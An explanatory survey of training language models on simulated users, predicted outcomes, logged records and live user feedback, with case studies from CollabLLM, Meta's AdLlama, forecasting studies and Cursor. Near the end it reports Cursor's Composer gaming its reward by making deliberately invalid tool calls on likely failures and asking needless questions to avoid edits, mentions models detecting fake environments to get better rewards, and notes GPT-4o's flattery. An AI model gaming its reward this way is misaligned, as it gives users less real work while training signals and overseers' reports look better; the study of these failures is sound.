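Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score each reply by simulating several ways the conversation might continue and averaging the scores of the resulting conversations:

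conversation score = task success − min(λ × length, 1) + interactivity

Here λ sets the penalty for making the user read and write more. A language model rates interactivity, meaning how engaging the conversation is, from 0 to 1. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, simulates a user with a goal that the assistant can't see. Looking two turns ahead gave most of the benefit at a reasonable cost.

In one example, a user asked for a program that splits a text file into words. One reply gave code immediately, but the code also deleted common words, which the user hadn't requested. A second reply asked which method the user wanted. A judge who saw only the replies preferred the first because it looked more complete. When the simulation ran two turns ahead, the second reply scored much higher because the answer to its question led to correct code.

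With simulated users, the trained model performed tasks 18.5% better on average than the same model instructed to ask questions. The absolute gains were modest. The share of programs that passed their tests rose from 11% to 13%, and the share of math problems solved rose from 12.5% to 16.5%. Interactivity rose by 46.3%, but the training had rewarded it directly.

The test with real people is more informative. In it, 201 people each wrote a document with one of three assistants. The trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4% compared with the original model, though some users complained that it asked for information they had already given. On a separate set of questions, training increased how often the model asked for clarification from 16% to 53% when the question was ambiguous, but also from 10% to 28% when it was already clear.

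### Do simulated users behave like people?

Most user simulators are ordinary chatbots told to act like a user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight. The simulated users were too cooperative. They gave all their details at the start, rarely seemed unsure, and quietly tried something else when the agent made a mistake, whereas people objected. The agents therefore succeeded more often with simulated users than with real ones.

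The simulators also rated the service too generously. On an index that combines behaviour, task success and ratings, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 for similarity to people, while groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. More capable models were not reliably better simulators.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, measured how much the choice of user simulator matters for training. They trained copies of one small assistant with the same algorithm and judges, changing only the simulator. One simulator was a chatbot playing a user. Another was the same chatbot after fine-tuning on real users' messages from WildChat, a collection of conversations. Then 283 people used pairs of assistants side by side for writing tasks and chose the better reply at each turn.

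| Assistant | Score with the role-playing simulator (0 to 100) | Score with a simulator that neither assistant trained with (0 to 100) | How often people preferred it to the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 61.1 | – |
| Trained with the role-playing simulator | 88.5 | 73.0 | 50.6% (confidence interval 46.5 to 54.9) |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator | 88.7 | 82.8 | 58.1% (54.3 to 61.8) |

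The two trained assistants scored almost the same with the role-playing simulator, but people preferred only one of them to the untrained version. The difference showed up in scores from the simulator in the next column, fine-tuned on later conversations. Making the role-player more realistic, with real opening messages and varied personalities, helped on an automatic benchmark but didn't close the gap. Using a larger model as the role-player made no clear difference, but a larger fine-tuned simulator produced a better assistant.

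These results seem to conflict with those of *CollabLLM*, which also used a role-playing simulator but did satisfy real users more. The two experiments used different assistants, judges and tasks for training. *CollabLLM* also scored conversations partly against known answers, which may have limited how far its assistant could exploit the simulator, but neither experiment tested this.

Fine-tuning on real messages doesn't guarantee a realistic simulated user either. Zhou and colleagues tested UserLM, an earlier simulator trained on WildChat, and it scored only 62.0 on their index. People who chat with an assistant about an essay probably behave differently from people who want an airline to change a booking. A developer building a health coach should fine-tune the simulator on messages from people using one.

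### Predicting the result of an expensive experiment

Simulation can also replace experiments that involve no people. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose changes to how other language models are built and trained, such as a different learning-rate schedule. Scoring a proposal properly requires training a language model with the change and measuring how well it predicts text. The researchers estimate that scoring 25,600 proposals this way could take about 1.15 million GPU-hours and cost over $16 million.

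The researchers instead used GPT-6 Sol to predict the results. It read the records of 100 real experiments and estimated how much each new proposal would help. This estimate was the main part of the reward. After steps 16, 40 and 64 of training, they ran some of the proposals with the highest predictions, for a total of 100, and added the real results to the records. GPT-6 Sol's parameters did not change at any point.

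The researchers tested proposals on new tasks by actually training the models. For models that write text one token at a time, the smaller model's proposals improved prediction by an average of 17.1 thousandths of a bit per byte of text. Before its own training, its proposals had worsened prediction by 7.9 on average. GPT-6 Sol's proposals, written with 300 real records to consult, improved prediction by 6.2. Most of the improvement came from one family of models, Qwen3, and in another, NanoChat, the average proposal was still slightly harmful. Predictions and experiments together cost about $40,000.

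#### How often the reward was wrong

Like GRPO, the algorithm reinforced proposals whose predicted rewards were above their group's average. The researchers ran some of these proposals to see how many had actual rewards below that average. They did the same for a version of the method that never added new results to the records.

| Training step | Reinforced proposals that were really below average, fixed records |
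|---|---|
| 16 | 18% |
| 64 | 46% |
| 128 | 55% |

With regular real experiments, the figure was between 30% and 36% at the same three steps. Neither version had received any new results at step 16, so the difference between them there is probably chance, but the rise from 18% to 55% is much larger. Over the same period, the share of pairs that the fixed-record predictor ranked correctly fell from 72% to 37%, which is worse than guessing. The predictor that received new results still ranked 61% correctly at step 128.

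Training had moved towards proposals that the predictor overrated, as happens with other learned substitutes for a score. One proposed change altered how much text a NanoChat model processes before each update. GPT-6 Sol predicted a reward of 0.7 to 1.25, but the actual reward was about −1.46. With fixed records, the share of NanoChat proposals that included this change rose from 30% to 79% by step 64. In the other version, the researchers ran seven proposals with the change after step 16, and five made the model worse. After those results were added to the records, the share fell to 8%.

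When the researchers tested randomly chosen proposals instead of those with the highest predictions, the average improvement fell from 17.1 to 10.8. Random selection missed the harmful NanoChat change in the first round, and the change's share reached 80% before the second round corrected it.

### Comparisons can distort probabilities

A world model may have to give the probability of each possible outcome, for example so that a developer can decide whether a piece of advice is too risky. Real frequencies are often hard to collect, so it is tempting to train the world model on comparisons, in the same way as a reward model. A judge looks at two predictions and picks the one closer to what happened. The usual training loss, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, is

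loss = −log [p(winner) / (p(winner) + p(loser))]

where p is the probability that the model gives each outcome.

Suppose a user walks on either zero or six days each week, with equal probability. When she walks on zero days, "three" is a closer prediction than "six", and when she walks on six, "three" is closer than "zero". Each of the three predictions therefore wins half of its comparisons with each of the others. The loss is lowest when the model gives all three the same probability, so the model gives a one-in-three chance to walking on three days, which never happens. The judge's answers are all truthful, and more comparisons wouldn't correct the error.

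Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, showed this with a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube past an object it mustn't touch. They calculated the true probabilities by running 80 combinations of friction, delay and position error for each push. Their language model's probabilities were accurate at first, but training on truthful comparisons moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that never occurred in the 80 runs. For one push, the model put the risk of an accident at 36.7%, when the true risk was 20.0%.

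A model trained on the same comparisons, but with a loss that took the judge's rule into account, did not show this distortion. The distortion's effect on decisions varied. With the safety threshold chosen before training, the share of all pushes that the model wrongly rejected rose from about 2% to 13%, and it lost about 3 points of utility per decision. When the researchers removed physically impossible outcomes from the list, the drop in utility averaged less than 1 point. The experiment covers one task, one model and one judge, but the walking example shows that the distortion comes from the training loss rather than the robot. A developer who needs probabilities should train on what actually happened, or model how the judge chooses.

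### Limiting the harm from simulator errors

The main objection to simulated training is that the policy can learn the simulator's mistakes, as experiments by Suh and Lin and their colleagues show. Liang and colleagues reply that errors in the world model matter less if the policy's words can't influence those errors. Their results with the smaller world model support this. Although it simulated outcomes less accurately, utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12 and stayed far above the −0.71 from immediate feedback.

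In the health coach example, this reply works for some simulator errors but not others. If the simulator overestimates every user's chance of walking by 10 percentage points regardless of the message, subtracting the baseline removes the error. If it overestimates the benefit of two-hour walks, the coach will learn to recommend them, even though no wording can change the estimate. And if simulated users follow any plan that has bullet points, the coach will learn to write bullet points.

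Liang and colleagues' method prevents the assistant from influencing the facts about a product, but the simulated customer still reads the assistant's words before choosing. A simulated user must also read a coach's messages, because they work only by changing what people do. Similarly, GPT-6 Sol had to read each proposal to predict its result. The developer can still simulate the user's behavior and its effect on her health separately. One model predicts whether she will walk after reading a message. Another, like a surrogate index, predicts her blood pressure from her walking, age and medication, without seeing the message. The coach can exploit mistakes in the first model more easily, so most of the real data should go into checking it.

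The developer needs real data to judge whether the remaining errors are tolerable. If the simulator predicts that the coach's new messages will raise the share of users who walk this week from 40% to 60%, a trial with about 100 people per group can check that prediction. The trial should include the messages with the highest simulated scores, because training is about to reinforce them. The developer should also compare the simulator's ranking of several messages with the real ranking, and repeat the comparison as the policy changes, because a predictor that ranks well at step 16 may be worse than guessing by step 128. Between trials, a second simulator built from different users' data can warn of possible errors without the expense of another trial. If the simulated score keeps rising while real users walk no more than before, the developer should stop training and correct the simulator.

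Such a trial takes a week, but it can't check the predicted effect on blood pressure. The three human studies of simulated training don't help with this, because they measured people's reactions within a single session. Training directly on real users would avoid simulation errors, but it would bring back the delays and risks that made simulation attractive. For later effects such as blood pressure, the developer needs records of people whose outcomes are already known.

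## Learning from outcomes already on record

Suppose an older version of the health coach, which chose from a list of prepared messages, has been in use for three years. For each message, the records include the user's blood pressure a year later and the information the system had about her when it chose the message. A developer who trains on these records doesn't have to wait for results or try untested messages on anyone, and the outcomes are real, unlike a simulator's. But they are as noisy as new ones, so learning to choose between a specific and a vague message still takes about 6,900 outcomes, though a large company may already have that many.

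A more serious limitation is that each record shows only what happened after the message the old system chose. Nobody knows how the same user would have responded to a different message.

### Reweighting old results

A new policy would send a different mix of messages, so a plain average of the recorded results doesn't predict how well it would do. Importance weighting corrects for this by multiplying each result by

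weight = new policy's probability of the message / old system's probability of it

If the old system sent a message 10% of the time and the new policy would send it 50% of the time, each recorded result for that message counts five times.

Suppose the old system sent 1,000 users either a specific message (10% of the time) or a vague one (90%). Of the 100 who got the specific message, 60 walked that week. Of the 900 who got the vague one, 360 walked. A new policy that would send each message half the time gives the specific message a weight of 5 and the vague one a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56. The new policy's estimated success rate is

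(60 × 5 + 360 × 0.56) / 1,000 = 50%

This estimate is halfway between the two messages' success rates of 60% and 40%, as it should be. The weights contain the new policy's probabilities, so software can differentiate the estimate and adjust the policy to raise it.

The estimate is right on average, but it is noisy if the old system rarely sent a message that the new policy favours. The table shows the effect of the specific message becoming rarer in the records. The last column gives the number of users who would provide about as much information if the new policy had sent the messages itself.

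| Old system's probability of the specific message | Users who received it, out of 1,000 | Weight | Change in the estimate if one more of them walks | Equivalent number of users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 5 | 0.5 points | 360 |
| 1% | 10 | 50 | 5 points | 40 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 500 | 50 points | 4 |

If the old system never sent the specific message, there are no results for that message to reweight. The formula then estimates the new policy's success rate at 20% because it counts half of the policy's messages as failures. More records from the same system wouldn't correct this.

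*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) calls these gaps blind spots and shows that they can also make a bad policy look good. If rewards range from −1 to 0, counting an untried action as 0 gives it the best possible score. In the paper's example, a good policy earns −0.1 on average, and a bad one earns −0.7 but puts 60% of its probability on untried actions. If those actions would all have earned −1, the bad policy's estimated average is also −0.1, however much data the developer has.

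The developer can ban untried actions, predict their rewards, or consider only policies that seldom choose them. Sachdeva and colleagues found the last option particularly effective and the most convenient in practice.

Importance weighting also requires the old system's probabilities, which many companies don't save. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026), which trains a language model on past conversations with users, notes that its records lack the probabilities needed for an exact correction. *Effective Evaluation using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (2017) notes that a system can prevent blind spots by keeping every action's probability above a small minimum. Companies have to set this minimum and arrange to save the probabilities before the system collects the records.

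The weights vary much more for free text, where the ratios for individual tokens multiply. *Doubly Robust Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation with Large Action Spaces* (2023) explains that a wide range of weights makes the estimate very noisy when there are many possible actions. One way to reduce the noise is to train a model to predict the reward and apply the weights only to its errors:

estimate = average predicted reward under the new policy + average of [weight × (actual reward − predicted reward)]

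According to *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (2024), this estimate is right on average if either the predictions or the recorded probabilities are correct. When the predictions are accurate, the weights multiply only small errors.

Developers can also train the new policy on predicted rewards alone, without the weights. Meta did this with a model that writes advertisements.

### AdLlama

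Facebook advertisers can write an ad and ask a tool called Text Generation to suggest variations. Meta released the tool in November 2023 with a 7-billion-parameter language model, Llama 2 Chat, that it had fine-tuned to imitate a set of rewritten ads. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a later model, AdLlama, on records of which ads people had clicked.

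The records came from advertisers who had tried several human-written texts for the same ad, with the same image, title and target audience. The researchers kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters with at least 2,000 views. They put these into about 7 million pairs that differed only in the text, and marked the text with the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by views) as the better one. They then trained a reward model to predict the better text in each pair. A model trained to predict each text's click-through rate directly was worse at ranking similar texts.

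The reward model picked the right text in about 57% of new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy was this low partly because the labels are noisy. Suppose two texts have true click-through rates of 3.1% and 3.3%, and 2,000 people see each. The better text will get more clicks only about 64% of the time, so even a perfect judge would appear wrong in more than a third of such pairs. Much of this noise averages out over millions of pairs.

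Differences in who saw each text may have added another error. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) examined 181,890 A/B tests in which advertisers compared versions of a campaign. Meta's software shows each version to the people it expects to respond, so the versions can reach different audiences. In 22% of the comparisons of audience characteristics, the audiences differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations. The tool that supplied AdLlama's training data also automatically adjusts which text people see. Some texts may therefore have won because Meta showed them to people who click more.

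The researchers then trained the language model with PPO to maximise

reward model's score − β × (KL divergence from the original model) − α × (length of the text)

where β and α set the size of the penalties. The KL penalty limits drift, as usual, and the length penalty counteracts the model's tendency to write longer and longer ads. Even so, after enough training the text became repetitive or irrelevant while the score kept rising. The researchers chose a version from before this happened, using a second reward model trained on different data and a small number of human ratings.

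*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes another way to handle this problem. After each update, the method retrains the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to texts the current policy is more likely to write. This doesn't require new ratings, but reweighting can't supply missing information about texts unlike any in the records.

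#### The test on advertisers

From February to April 2024, Meta ran a 10-week A/B test with 34,849 American advertisers. It randomly gave each advertiser either AdLlama or an improved version of the imitation model. Advertisers could use, edit or ignore the model's suggestions. They created about 640,000 ad variations.

After adjustment for factors such as each advertiser's past performance, click-through rates were 6.7% higher with AdLlama (p = 0.03), a rise from about 3.1% to 3.3%. The standard error implies a confidence interval from about 0.7% to 13%, so the test supports an improvement but leaves its size very uncertain. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations (19.9 each instead of 16.8), but they did not create more ads. Jiang and colleagues think this suggests that advertisers liked AdLlama's suggestions better.

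The researchers acknowledge that purchases are the real goal, and that they used clicks because purchases are too rare and noisy. If 3% of people who see an ad click on it and 2% of those who click buy something, detecting a 10% relative rise in clicks takes about 52,000 views of each version, while detecting the same relative rise in purchases takes about 2.7 million.

The paper calls the result a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, but it doesn't report any sales. If people who clicked became 6.3% less likely to buy, perhaps because the ads attracted more casual visitors, advertisers would have sold no more than before. The paper also has no data on whether buyers were happy or would have bought the product anyway. A model can learn to make a product sound better than it is whether it is rewarded for clicks or for sales.

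#### A similar system at Alibaba

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, used click records to train a model that writes product titles for an online shop run by Alibaba. They first trained it on 50,000 pairs in which a generated title had a higher click-through rate than the human-written one. After this training, the model's titles beat the human-written ones only 42.1% of the time.

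They traced much of the problem to titles that few people had seen. With 100 views, a title can win by four clicks to three. Models trained on products with at most 100 views picked the better title in 52.3% of test pairs, compared with 57.6% for models trained on products with more than 500 views.

The researchers then ran each comparison in two identical groups of users. A pair counted fully in training if the same title won in both groups, and half as much otherwise. They also gave more weight to larger differences in clicks and generated a wider variety of titles. The new system raised click-through rates by 1.11% over human-written titles, and revenue per thousand views by 1.02%. The revenue gain is better evidence of commercial value than clicks alone, but it doesn't show whether the buyers benefited.

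### Forecasting

Forecasting avoids the main problem with old records because a forecast seldom changes the event, though a public prediction that a bank will fail can. A developer can therefore use the recorded result of an election to score any forecast of it, including one that nobody made at the time. The developer doesn't need to estimate missing outcomes or correct for the probabilities with which past actions were chosen. The developer can also sample several forecasts of the same event, as GRPO requires.

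Researchers often use the Brier reward:

R = −(p − y)²

where p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% earns −0.04 if the event happens and −0.64 if it doesn't. If the event's true probability is 70%, that forecast earns −0.22 on average. An honest forecast of 70% earns −0.21, and a forecast of 100% earns −0.30. The model therefore does best, on average, by reporting the true probability. The Brier score is the same quantity without the minus sign, so lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

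#### Training on resolved questions

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model with this reward. They used 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet on events, and later added 100,000 automatically generated ones. For each Polymarket question, they picked a random date before the market closed and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model saw each question only once, in chronological order, because repeating questions taught it the answers.

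Ordinary GRPO made the model overconfident. The model put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% under a version of GRPO that didn't divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose, for example, that an event has a 90% chance of happening and the model samples forecasts of 90% and 100%. The 100% forecast earns 0.01 more if the event happens and 0.19 less if it doesn't, so it earns less on average. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two differences the same size, so training favours the 100% forecast because it earns more nine times out of ten.

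In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) scored forecasts with the log score, which is ln(p) if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it doesn't, where p is the forecast probability. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,120 generated questions, each paired with news from before the forecast date, and tested it on later events. A separate language model looked up what had happened. It was not given the forecasts, so the forecaster couldn't learn to influence its answers, and errors in those answers only added noise.

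The table gives Brier scores. The test sets differ in difficulty, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Study | Test questions | Before training | After training | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.215 | 0.190 | 0.202 for OpenAI's o1, 0.151 for market prices |
| *Future-as-Label* | 293 from Metaculus, a forecasting site | 0.247 | 0.179 | 0.211 for a model seven times as large |
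| *Future-as-Label* | 500 generated | 0.243 | 0.198 | 0.226 for the same larger model |

The gains are large for so little training data. In the first study, the final score came from combining seven forecasts per question, and the market was still clearly more accurate. In simulated trading, the model earned $52 on bets costing $433. Nearly all the profit came from questions with a market price between 40% and 60%.

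Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, from March 2026, reports a similar experiment by the forecasting company Mantic. Training on about 10,000 resolved questions raised an open model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, level with the best general models in the comparison. On this scale, 0 means always answering 50% and 100 means perfect foresight. Without prepared research or forecasting tools, the model gained only 3 points from training. Mantic found that training was more stable with the Brier reward than with the log score, possibly because the Brier reward can't fall below −1. A forecast of 0.1% for an event that happens scores −6.9 under the log score, so a single such forecast can dominate an update.

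Training on more questions doesn't always improve a model. *Curating the Future* found that questions generated directly from the news made a model worse, while a carefully selected set made it better.

#### Waiting one day

In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on questions about events that hadn't happened yet. Each evening, the system produced 500 questions about the next day, such as whether the temperature in Dallas would fall within a certain range. The model searched the web and gave a probability for each one. The next evening, the system looked up the results, gave each stored forecast a Brier reward and updated the model.

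After eight days, three small models had generally become more accurate and better calibrated. (A model is well calibrated if, for example, events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.) The models also did better on question types they hadn't trained on, such as predicting a price.

Over five days, 35.65% of questions had no available answer when the system checked, and it discarded them. At that rate, eight days would leave about 2,600 usable questions. Discarding the unanswered questions could also bias training against events that are often postponed or reported late. The models could also look up prediction markets. A model that learns to copy the market price will earn good rewards without learning much about forecasting, and it will have nothing to copy when asked about an event without a market.

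### When later information leaks into training

Training on past events works only if the model can't see what happened next. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the common safeguard of asking a search engine only for pages from before a cutoff date. They collected about 100 pages for each of 393 resolved questions. For 71% of the questions, at least one page from Google contained major information from after the cutoff date, and for 41% at least one page revealed the answer. For DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

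Some pages had an old publication date but new content. For a question about North Korean missile tests, Google returned a database that first appeared in 2017 but listed launches up to 2023. An article from 2016 had a list of related stories that mentioned a launch in December 2023. Other pages gave the wrong date or revealed the answer by leaving something out. For example, a timeline of American conflict with Iran up to 2025 mentioned no war.

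The researchers then gave a model different sets of pages for 93 questions. With pages that had no later information, its Brier score was 0.242, hardly better than always answering 50%. With pages that strongly hinted at or revealed the answer, its score was 0.108. During training, leaks like these would reward the model for finding pages that give away the answer, and it can't find such pages for events that haven't happened yet.

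A search engine's ranking can reveal what later became important, even when every page with later information has been removed. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a search for "October 7" limited to pages from before 2022. The top results reflected the importance the date gained only after the 2023 attack on Israel.

The choice of questions can leak information too. Suppose a developer collects only resolved questions, and one asks whether something will happen before 2030. If the question resolved before 2030, the event must have happened, so the model can learn to answer yes to such questions. Turtel and colleagues avoided this in their test set by using only questions scheduled to close before they collected the data.

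A safer method is to save web pages as they were on each date and give the model a search tool that uses only those copies. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2026) gave models access to past revisions of Wikipedia pages, which serve a similar purpose. Health records need the same care. If a clinic updates a user's medication list after her final reading, the list may reveal the result the model is supposed to predict.

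### Citations as a reward

A scientific paper's influence may take decades to become clear, but old papers already have long citation records. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used these records to train one model to judge research ideas and another to propose them. They built 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, one with many more citations than the other. The judge read the titles and abstracts and received a reward of 1 for picking the paper with more citations and 0 otherwise.

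Training raised a 30-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 69.7% to 82.7%. A pair counted as correct only if the judge gave the right answer with the papers in both orders. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6%, but on 1,000 test pairs that difference could easily be due to chance. The trained judge did as well on papers from 2025, after its training data ended. Training also improved its predictions of peer reviewers' scores. Its accuracy rose even when both papers came from the same researcher, so it wasn't relying only on famous names.

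The second model read a highly cited paper and proposed several follow-up ideas. A smaller version of the judge compared the ideas in pairs, and each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. Three other language models preferred the trained model's ideas to the untrained model's 81.5% of the time. Training with a judge that had never learned from citations gave a win rate of 73.0%, so learning from citations added only 8.5 points. Nobody carried out the proposed research, and the researchers acknowledge that language models' opinions may not reflect the research's real impact.

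Citations measure how often other researchers mention a paper, whether to build on its results, use its data or point out a mistake. Papers on fashionable topics get more citations because more people are writing about those topics, and an important discovery may go unnoticed for years. The judge's success with reviewers' scores suggests that it learned something about quality as well as popularity, although reviewers follow fashions too. For the newest papers, the citation count is also an early surrogate for lasting influence.

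The judge can be right about existing papers and still be a poor guide to new research. Suppose papers on a certain method get many citations because they were the first to use it. The judge correctly learns to favour the method, and the second model then proposes more papers about it, but these can't earn citations for being first.

### Predicting an outcome and causing one

The same problem can make a coach useless even if its reward model predicts perfectly. Suppose the records cover 1,000 users who had been walking regularly and 1,000 who hadn't, and 70% of the walkers and 40% of the others ended the year with controlled blood pressure. The old system congratulated 900 of the walkers and 100 of the others, and the congratulations had no effect on anyone.

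Among the users it congratulated, 67% had controlled blood pressure, compared with 43% of the rest. A model without data on who was walking could use the congratulations to predict blood pressure quite well. But a coach trained on its predictions would learn to congratulate everyone, and nobody's blood pressure would improve. A coach's messages have to improve blood pressure, whereas a weather forecaster can use anything that predicts rain because the forecast doesn't have to cause it.

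If the old system chose at random with known probabilities, importance weighting gives the right answer here. The system congratulated walkers 90% of the time and other users 10%. To estimate what would happen if it congratulated everyone, the developer weights the congratulated walkers by 1/0.9 and the other congratulated users by 1/0.1. The estimated success rate is 55%. The same calculation for congratulating nobody also gives 55%, which correctly shows that the congratulations had no effect.

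This works because the records contain the reason for each choice. If human coaches had chosen whom to congratulate by how motivated people sounded on the phone, and nobody had written that down, the developer couldn't calculate the weights. The developer would have to choose some new messages at random and wait for the results, because a larger database or a more accurate predictor wouldn't solve the problem.

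## Learning from users while the model is in service

The developer of a coach already in service can collect the missing results from ordinary use. The coach picks some messages at random and records the probability of each pick, and the next version learns from what users do after reading them. This method needs neither a simulator nor old records, but real users receive the bad messages, and training can use only the results that arrive soon.

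### The procedure

1. **Record.** For each output, save what the model knew, what it wrote, its probability of writing that, and the version number. Then save what the user did.
2. **Score.** Turn the user's behaviour into a reward.
3. **Update.** Train on data from the version now in service, so that the data are on-policy.
4. **Test.** Run the new version on a fixed set of tasks to check that it hasn't lost abilities. Engineers call these regression tests.
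5. **Release to some users.** Choose them at random and leave the rest with the old version.
6. **Compare the two groups.** Include some measures that are not part of the reward.
7. **Repeat.** If the new version does no harm, give it to everyone and start again.

A round can't end until enough feedback has arrived to outweigh the noise. If a change in wording raises the chance of success from 50% to 51%, detecting it takes at least 4 × 0.25 / 0.01², or 10,000 outcomes, by the earlier rule for learning one choice. A service that handles 400 million requests a day gets 10,000 requests in about two seconds. A coach that sends one message a day to each of 1,000 users needs ten days, plus the wait for the last results. The toothbrushing app described earlier, with 79 people in its trial, updated its algorithm once a week.

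### Accepted and rejected suggestions

Programming tools have many users and quick feedback. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains two models on its customers' behaviour. One of them, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer can accept the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains how the company trains Tab on whether programmers accept its suggestions.

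Wrong suggestions distract people, so the model has to know when to suggest nothing. One solution is a separate filter. GitHub Copilot, a rival product, used one in 2022 that calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. It hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor instead trained Tab itself to hold back, with a reward that in simplified form is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average

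0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of being accepted earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance earns −0.15, so the best policy shows a suggestion only when its chance is above 25%. For any other threshold t, the rewards would be 1 − t for an accepted suggestion and −t for a rejected one. The model never has to output the probability. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's length and opportunities to suggest edits elsewhere in the code.

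Each training step needs suggestions from the latest version, so Cursor has to release that version and observe how users respond, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours per step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same number of requests, programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and the improvement came from leaving out unwanted ones. If users had accepted 30% of the old model's suggestions, the number they rejected would have fallen by about 30%, sparing them many interruptions. However, programmers decide whether to accept a suggestion within seconds and may delete it a minute later, so the acceptance rate doesn't measure whether they keep the code.

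### A new coding agent every five hours

Cursor's other model, Composer, is an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code across a whole project. Most of its reinforcement learning takes place in simulated coding sessions, which Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor had also begun training it on real sessions. They say the company did this because users are much harder to simulate than their computers.

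In each round, Cursor collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current version, converts users' reactions into rewards and updates all the model's parameters. It then runs regression tests and releases the new version if scores haven't dropped significantly. A round takes about five hours. Jackson and colleagues found the reward so noisy that training needed large batches even with on-policy data. The regression tests include CursorBench, a set of tasks from the work of Cursor's own engineers. Its requests are short and vague, with a median length of 390 characters, and the median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public tests.

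They compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edits that stayed in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

Cursor did not publish confidence intervals or the underlying rates. If 80% of edits previously stayed in the code, a relative rise of 2.28% would bring the figure to about 82%. The first two measures are probably close to the rewards used in training, so they show that training improved what it was meant to improve, but they are weaker evidence that the software got better.

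#### Two ways around the reward

Composer often has to call a tool, for example to read a file. At first Cursor discarded every example in which the call was invalid. Composer learned to make an invalid call on tasks it would probably fail, and so avoided a negative reward.

Discarding an example has the same effect on the update as giving it an advantage of zero. Suppose a success gets a reward of 1, a failure gets −1 and the baseline is 0. On a task that Composer solves 20% of the time, a genuine attempt gets −0.6 on average. Training therefore makes genuine attempts less likely and broken calls, which were discarded, more likely, even though broken calls are never rewarded. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Its account doesn't include how it noticed the problem.

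Composer also learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit looked risky, because part of the reward depended on its edits and it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward meant that the incentive to ask never reversed, and without a correction Composer would have edited less and less. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate. Tab's reward also gives 0 for doing nothing, but doing nothing matters more for an agent, because the programmer has asked for a change and still needs it, while a programmer who sees no Tab suggestion just keeps typing.

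#### Do real users make cheating easier to catch?

Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real users helps expose reward hacking. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users want working code and will object, so developers learn about every attempted hack as they would from a bug report.

Neither of their cases supports this very well. A broken tool call may have annoyed the user, but Cursor had discarded the example, so the annoyance didn't affect the reward. The needless questions didn't lower the reward either, and Cursor found them only through monitoring. Monitoring also works in simulations. While training Composer 2 on simulated sessions, Cursor saw the model start to leave long reasoning in code comments or use only the terminal, and Cursor sometimes added rewards to correct such habits. It also found unexpected reward hacking in the simulated tasks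 for the later Composer 2.5.

Training on real user sessions removes one opportunity for a model to cheat. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, says that a model can sometimes tell that it is in a fake environment and then tries tricks to get a better reward. Users also complain quickly about failures they can see, but they are much less likely to complain about mistakes they can't see or behaviour they enjoy, such as the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o.

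#### Defects that appear months later

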